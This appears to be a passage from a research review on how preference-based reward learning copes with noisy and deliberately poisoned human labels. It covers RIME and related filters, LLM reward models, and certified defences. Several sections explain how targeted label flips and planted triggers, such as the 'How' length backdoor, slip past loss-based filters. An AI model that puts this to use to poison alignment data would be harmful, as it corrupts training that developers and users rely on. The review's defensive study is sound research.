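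RIME has a higher average return than PEBBLE in 93 of the 132 feature-dependent settings for which the paper reports both methods. It leads in 24 of 28 settings on Quadruped, 20 of 28 on Walker and 39 of 48 on the robot-arm tasks, but in only 10 of 28 on Cheetah. Which method does better can also depend on the error rate. With margin-dependent noise on Button Press, RIME's average return is 2,781 and PEBBLE's is 1,151 at a 20% error rate, but at 40% RIME's is 68 and PEBBLE's is 293.

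The more worrying result for RIME is that, under ordinary uniform noise, one study found it better than PEBBLE on Walker and another found it worse. With 1,000 labels and a 30% error rate, Cheng and colleagues reported a return of 741 for RIME and 431 for PEBBLE. Li and colleagues, using the same number of labels, got 363 for RIME and 535 for PEBBLE. Their Quadruped results were close to the original ones. It isn't clear why the Walker results differ so much, but the gap is a reason not to rely on any single figure for how much noise RIME can tolerate.

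Most individual comparisons are also weak, because each average comes from five runs and standard deviations above 100 are common on the locomotion tasks. The drop from 473 to 182 on Cheetah is large enough to trust, but many smaller differences are not. For one of the hybrid noises, Li and colleagues tried several mixes and chose one separately for each locomotion task and error rate, so the results for that noise are closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

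A partial remedy is to give less weight to the pairs on which the teacher is most likely to err, or to drop them. On Walker with similarity noise, this consistently beat RIME when the error rate was known. When it wasn't, keeping only the half of the pairs least likely to be mislabeled still helped at error rates of 30% and 40%. Both approaches require the user to know what kind of mistake the teacher makes. That may be realistic for segments that look alike, since a designer could reasonably guess that people find them hard, but it is much less so for an unfamiliar bias.

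Li and colleagues also collected labels from three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that reads images. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the smallest version got 45.8% of the labels wrong, mostly on similar images. RIME still learned a usable policy from these labels, while the same rate of random errors made it fail completely. This resembles the result with the students, but in four of the other five combinations of model and task, RIME did worse with the model's labels than with equally frequent random errors. The tests with the larger models used only one run each.

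### Reward models for language models

Small-loss selection has done less well in recent work on language models. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares its method, SelectiveRM, with Co-teaching, the two-network method that inspired TREND's exchange. The labels rate single responses as good or bad instead of comparing pairs. With 20% of the training labels flipped, a reward model trained without a filter on UltraFeedback, a large collection of rated responses, had an R² (the share of the variation in the correct labels that the model explains) of 0.395. Co-teaching raised this to 0.416 and SelectiveRM to 0.461.

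SelectiveRM also leaves out suspicious labels, but it matches labels to predictions across the whole batch instead of relying only on the model's loss on each response. A label and a prediction match well only if their responses have similar meanings and the label agrees with the prediction. SelectiveRM leaves out the share with the worst matches, so a label looks suspicious when it conflicts with the model's predictions for similar responses.

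Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, made the test harder by letting the chance of an error vary from one response to another. They also set aside 5% of the original training data as verified labels. CleanRM uses these to estimate a separate error rate for each response, then corrects the loss accordingly instead of discarding anything. The R² scores were:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
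|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Co-teaching | 0.006 | 0.407 | 0.685 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Co-teaching did better than using no filter every time, but it achieved only a small part of the available gain on UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. On HelpSteer, it did no better than always predicting the average. Its two networks used the same fixed text representations, which may have made their mistakes more alike than usual.

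Several older methods also used verified labels but scored below SelectiveRM, which had none, so verified labels are not enough by themselves. When Pan and colleagues replaced CleanRM's separate estimates with one error rate for all responses, its score on HelpSteer fell from 0.343 to 0.100. On UltraFeedback, the benefit of more verified labels levelled off at about 60% of the reserved set, or roughly 3% of the training data. The extra labels made almost no difference at a 5% error rate but helped noticeably at 15%.

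Even 3% of a dataset this size is thousands of verified ratings, more than the entire label budget for Walker. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, point out that verified labels can be expensive or unavailable. Their method translates each prompt into Chinese and back, then learns to weight the training pairs so that the model's preferences stay stable when the prompt is reworded. It needs no verified labels, but a model can be consistently wrong, so stability is weaker evidence than a trusted judgment.

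## Does the filter stop deliberately poisoned preferences?

Small-loss selection stops an attacker only when the altered labels conflict with what the reward model has learned from the honest ones. An attacker can avoid that conflict by choosing which labels to change. None of the studies cited here tests RIME or TREND against an attacker who tries to induce a particular behaviour or plants a hidden trigger. The evidence comes from one test of RIME on errors designed to pass its threshold, and from several studies of poisoned preferences in other systems, mostly language models.

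### What the attacker wants

An attacker's crudest aim is to make the agent perform badly in general. The filter has an advantage here because the labels that would change the reward model most also have the highest losses. For example, RIME's final threshold on Walker accepts no label whose effect on the model would exceed about 62% of the maximum. But the attacker can still alter labels on pairs that the model rates as nearly equal or already ranks wrongly. The altered labels then have moderate or low losses, so many of them pass the filter.

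Another attacker might want to promote a chosen behaviour, such as a particular gait. The altered labels then all favour that gait, and the reward model can learn this preference as a general rule. If honest teachers regularly mark the gait as worse, the altered labels have a high loss at first. If honest teachers rarely compare it with anything, the model starts near 50/50 on those pairs, so the altered labels start with only a moderate loss, which falls as the model trains on them. The altered labels can be a large majority of the labels on pairs that include the gait even when they are a small share of all labels.

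A backdoor changes an agent's behaviour only when a certain trigger is present, such as an object in the scene or a word in a question. The poisoned labels that plant the backdoor should soon have a low loss, because the trigger predicts them reliably and few honest labels contradict that pattern.

RIME doesn't filter its first batch of labels, which helps both of these attackers. Altered labels in that batch train the reward model regardless of their loss. If the model learns the pattern, later altered labels that follow it will have low loss and pass the filter. TREND filters from the start, but its three reward models would probably all learn the same pattern.

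### Errors placed where RIME is weakest

The direct test comes from Li and colleagues, who added an adversarial condition to their study of feature-dependent noise. For each pair, they calculated how far the wrong answer was from the reward model's current prediction, then gave wrong labels to the pairs with the smallest distance. The errors therefore fell first on pairs that the model already ranked the wrong way round, and then on pairs it rated as nearly equal. These are RIME's average returns:

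| Task | Uniform, 10% wrong | Adversarial, 10% wrong | Uniform, 30% wrong | Adversarial, 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 848 | 898 | 363 | 550 |
| Cheetah | 652 | 565 | 473 | 408 |
| Quadruped | 575 | 508 | 313 | 85 |
| Button Press | 3,806 | 3,069 | 2,782 | 714 |
| Sweep Into | 3,467 | 1,416 | 1,718 | 87 |
| Hammer | 4,058 | 2,231 | 2,391 | 814 |

Adversarial errors gave a lower return than uniform errors in 19 of 24 comparisons at error rates from 10% to 40%. On Hammer, 10% adversarial errors lowered the return about as much as 30% uniform errors. Each average comes from only five runs, but the drop on Button Press at 30% is large compared with the variation between runs. The drop on Quadruped at 30% is less certain because it is only slightly larger than the standard deviation of the uniform-noise result.

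Walker accounts for four of the five exceptions. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the filter's ability to remove noise depends on the task. One possible reason is that a wrong label barely changes the model when it matches the model's prediction. The model misses a correction, but it isn't pushed strongly in the wrong direction, as it would be if the label on a clear pair were reversed. If the pairs that the model misranks on Walker are mostly close in true quality, missing those corrections would do little harm.

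The paper reports no adversarial results for PEBBLE, so it isn't clear whether RIME still did better than an unfiltered method. RIME's adversarial score is well above PEBBLE's score with 30% uniform errors on Button Press (714 vs. 259), but below it on Quadruped (85 vs. 130).

A real attacker would find these errors hard to reproduce, because the test used the true label for every pair and the reward model's current predictions. Li and colleagues call this noise hypothetical because it assumes knowledge of the true labels. The test also measured only general performance. An attacker who wants one odd behaviour in one situation has no reason to lower the overall return, so the good result on Walker is not evidence that RIME would stop such an attack.

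### Promoting a chosen behaviour

Attackers with a specific aim can succeed with far fewer wrong labels than the number of random errors needed to defeat RIME. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) flipped labels to promote or demote chosen outcomes in simulated robot control, Atari games, product recommendations and the safety training of a language model. Success rates varied considerably between tasks, but in many cases they were close to 100% with 1% to 10% of the labels flipped, and 0.3% was enough for the language model.

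RIME usually copes with a random error rate of 30%, but that doesn't show how safe it is against an attacker. With a budget of 1,000 labels, a single dishonest annotator could poison 1% to 10% of them by supplying 10 to 100 false labels.

Wu and colleagues also tried several defences designed for other kinds of poisoning. None worked consistently, and on the language-model task the attack still succeeded nearly every time. Checking the labels by hand isn't reliable either, because an altered preference can look like an unusual but sincere opinion.

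Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested a loss-based filter in *RLHFPoison*. They flipped 5% of the labels in a large safety dataset to make a language model give longer answers, which take more computation to generate, while keeping its safety training largely intact. Their filter dropped the 5% of training pairs with the highest losses.

| Training labels | Average answer length | Answers longer than the clean model's | Harmful answers |
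|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63 tokens | – | 7.4% |
| Poisoned, no filter | 86 tokens | 73% | 9.9% |
| Poisoned, high-loss pairs dropped | 77 tokens | 65% | 12.0% |

The filter removed about 40% of the extra length, even though it dropped exactly the same share of pairs as the attacker had altered. It also made harmful answers more common. The attack had avoided labels that a clean reward model would strongly contradict, so many of the pairs with the highest losses were probably unaltered. Dropping them may have weakened the safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, because the filtered and clean reward models both distinguished safe answers from harmful ones about 70% of the time.

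This filter was simpler than RIME or TREND. TREND discards 40% of the labels, so it might have caught more of the altered ones, but it would also have discarded many more honest ones. The result still shows that a loss filter can weaken a targeted attack without stopping it, and that the side effects can appear in a different part of the model's behaviour.

Attackers can also insert new pairs instead of changing existing labels. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) found detection ineffective because the inserted pairs were hard to distinguish from genuine ones. Training the reward model and the language model on separate data reduced the effect of the attack. This defense doesn't apply to PEBBLE and RIME, because their preference labels train only the reward model.

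*PoisonBench* tested 22 language models in eight scenarios and found that larger models were not always more resistant to poisoned preferences.

Theoretical work has examined how small an attack can be. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) analyses the minimum cost of steering a reward model to a chosen target by flipping labels. It argues that the most realistic attacker is an annotator who can change the label but not the text. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies the smallest set of flips that would produce a chosen policy in a language model. An attacker who needs to flip only a few labels can more easily choose flips that don't produce high losses.

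### Why triggers reverse the signal

Small-loss selection assumes that models learn correct labels first, but examples poisoned with a planted trigger can be the easiest to learn. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of a set of small colour photographs with nine different backdoor attacks. Each time, the loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. For six of the attacks, the poisoned loss was almost zero after two passes through the data, and stronger attacks generally produced faster drops. The trigger is easier to learn because a fixed pattern that always means "dog" is a much simpler rule than one for recognising dogs, which takes many varied examples to learn.

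Their defence therefore treats an unusually low early loss as a sign of poison, which is the reverse of small-loss selection. Simply deleting the low-loss images doesn't work well, for two reasons. Some poisoned images keep a high loss, and for the strongest attacks 50 or 100 of them are enough. Later in training, many clean images have low losses too. Anti-Backdoor Learning instead works in two stages:

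1. Early in training, whenever an image's loss falls below 0.5, the method pushes it back up. Clean images tend to stay near that level, while many poisoned ones still fall below it. The method then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest losses.
2. For the rest of training, the model learns normally from the other images but is pushed to fit the isolated ones badly, which breaks the link between the trigger and its label.

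Isolating 1% of the images was enough even when half the training set was poisoned. Against ten attacks, the method reduced the trigger's success to roughly that of random guessing, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images.

If triggered preference labels behave in the same way, RIME and TREND would keep the poisoned labels and discard unpoisoned ones. If 1% of the labels carried a trigger and all of them were among the 60% with the lowest losses, TREND would raise their share of the labels it trains on to 1.7%. RIME could also flip an unpoisoned label that contradicted the trigger, if the reward model had become confident enough.

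None of the studies cited here measures whether the loss on triggered preference labels falls this early. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), in its survey of earlier work, describes later defences that refined the idea, for example by repeatedly re-sorting the data into clean and poisoned groups. But an image trigger is linked to one fixed class, whereas a preference label depends on both options in a pair.

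Wang, Wu and colleagues showed that a reward model can learn a trigger from preference labels. In a second version of their attack, the trigger was a question beginning with "How". On those questions, the poisoned reward model scored the longer of two answers higher 65% of the time, compared with 33% for the clean model. On all other questions, both models favored the longer answer about 44% of the time, so testing only those questions would have revealed almost no sign of the attack.

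In that attack, the model had to learn that longer answers win only after certain questions. This rule is more complicated than a pattern in an image, so its loss may have fallen more slowly. The reward model was also trained for only two passes through the data, which leaves little time to separate early learning from late. Wang, Wu and colleagues applied their loss filter only to the version without a trigger, so their results don't show whether triggered labels would have had high or low losses.

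### Methods that state how many wrong labels they tolerate

RIME's theorem sets no limit on how many labels an attacker may alter. Other methods do set a limit, and some of their guarantees hold no matter which labels are wrong, while others depend on which ones are.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduces R3M, a method that treats wrong labels as rare outliers and estimates them together with the reward. A penalty keeps the number of suspected outliers small. As the dataset grows, R3M provably learns the true reward and identifies the outliers, provided the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the total. For example, if the number of wrong labels grew with the square root of the total, it would be about 32 in 1,000 labels but only 316 in 100,000. An attacker who controls a fixed 5% of the labels violates this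 condition.

R3M's guarantee also requires what Bukharin and colleagues call "proper regularity conditions". Limiting the number of wrong labels is therefore not enough for it to hold, and it may not cover every set of labels an attacker could choose.

*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method with a stronger guarantee. The method starts with a large set of possible reward functions and uses each batch of preferences to rule some out. It allows for a maximum share of wrong labels in each batch, because if it required agreement with every label, a single wrong one would permanently eliminate the true reward function. With batches of ten and a maximum of 20%, it keeps every reward function that agrees with at least eight labels. The true one agrees with all the correct labels, so it survives no matter which two are wrong.

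The limit applies to each batch separately. Three wrong labels out of 100 would satisfy a 20% limit overall, but if all three fell in the same batch of ten, the method would discard the true reward function.

Even when the condition holds, the method guarantees only that the true reward function survives, and the attacker's preferred function can survive too. Suppose the attacker's function matches the true reward except when a trigger is present. If every label on a triggered pair has been altered, this function agrees with all ten labels in the batch, so the method keeps it. Later answers could expose the difference, because the method asks about pairs on which the remaining functions disagree. But the method rules out the poisoned function only if at least three labels in one batch contradict it.

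*RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) applies the same voting idea to robot controllers that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. Its guarantee also holds wherever the wrong labels fall, as long as their share of the whole dataset stays within a limit. However, the proof covers an exact count of votes, while training uses a smooth approximation. The proof also doesn't establish which of the surviving controllers training will find.

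The experiments used only randomly reversed labels. A robot arm moving around obstacles took the preferred route in 88% of runs with clean labels and in 84% with 30% of the labels reversed. That is a good result for random errors, but it doesn't test the part of the guarantee that would matter against an attacker.

A more recent paper on defences, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), does include a targeted attack. It places RIME among methods that mainly address random noise or changes in the data. Its own method, for language models that learn directly from preferences, scores each pair by how much flipping its label would change training. It then removes the highest-scoring pairs, without trying to work out which labels are wrong. The score depends on the two responses and not on which one the label favours, so an attacker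 can't lower it by flipping the label.

The method limits how far any set of flipped labels can move training, as long as the user doesn't underestimate how many there are. The proof covers only a simple class of models with fixed text features and assumes that training stays within a bounded region. Yang and colleagues tested the method with 48,000 of 160,000 labels flipped and measured how far the resulting model was from one trained on clean labels. When the flips fell on the most influential pairs, removing those pairs cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attack aimed at a chosen policy, the method cut the distance only to 0.118, from 0.130 for a version that kept every pair and used the same penalty for moving away from the starting model.
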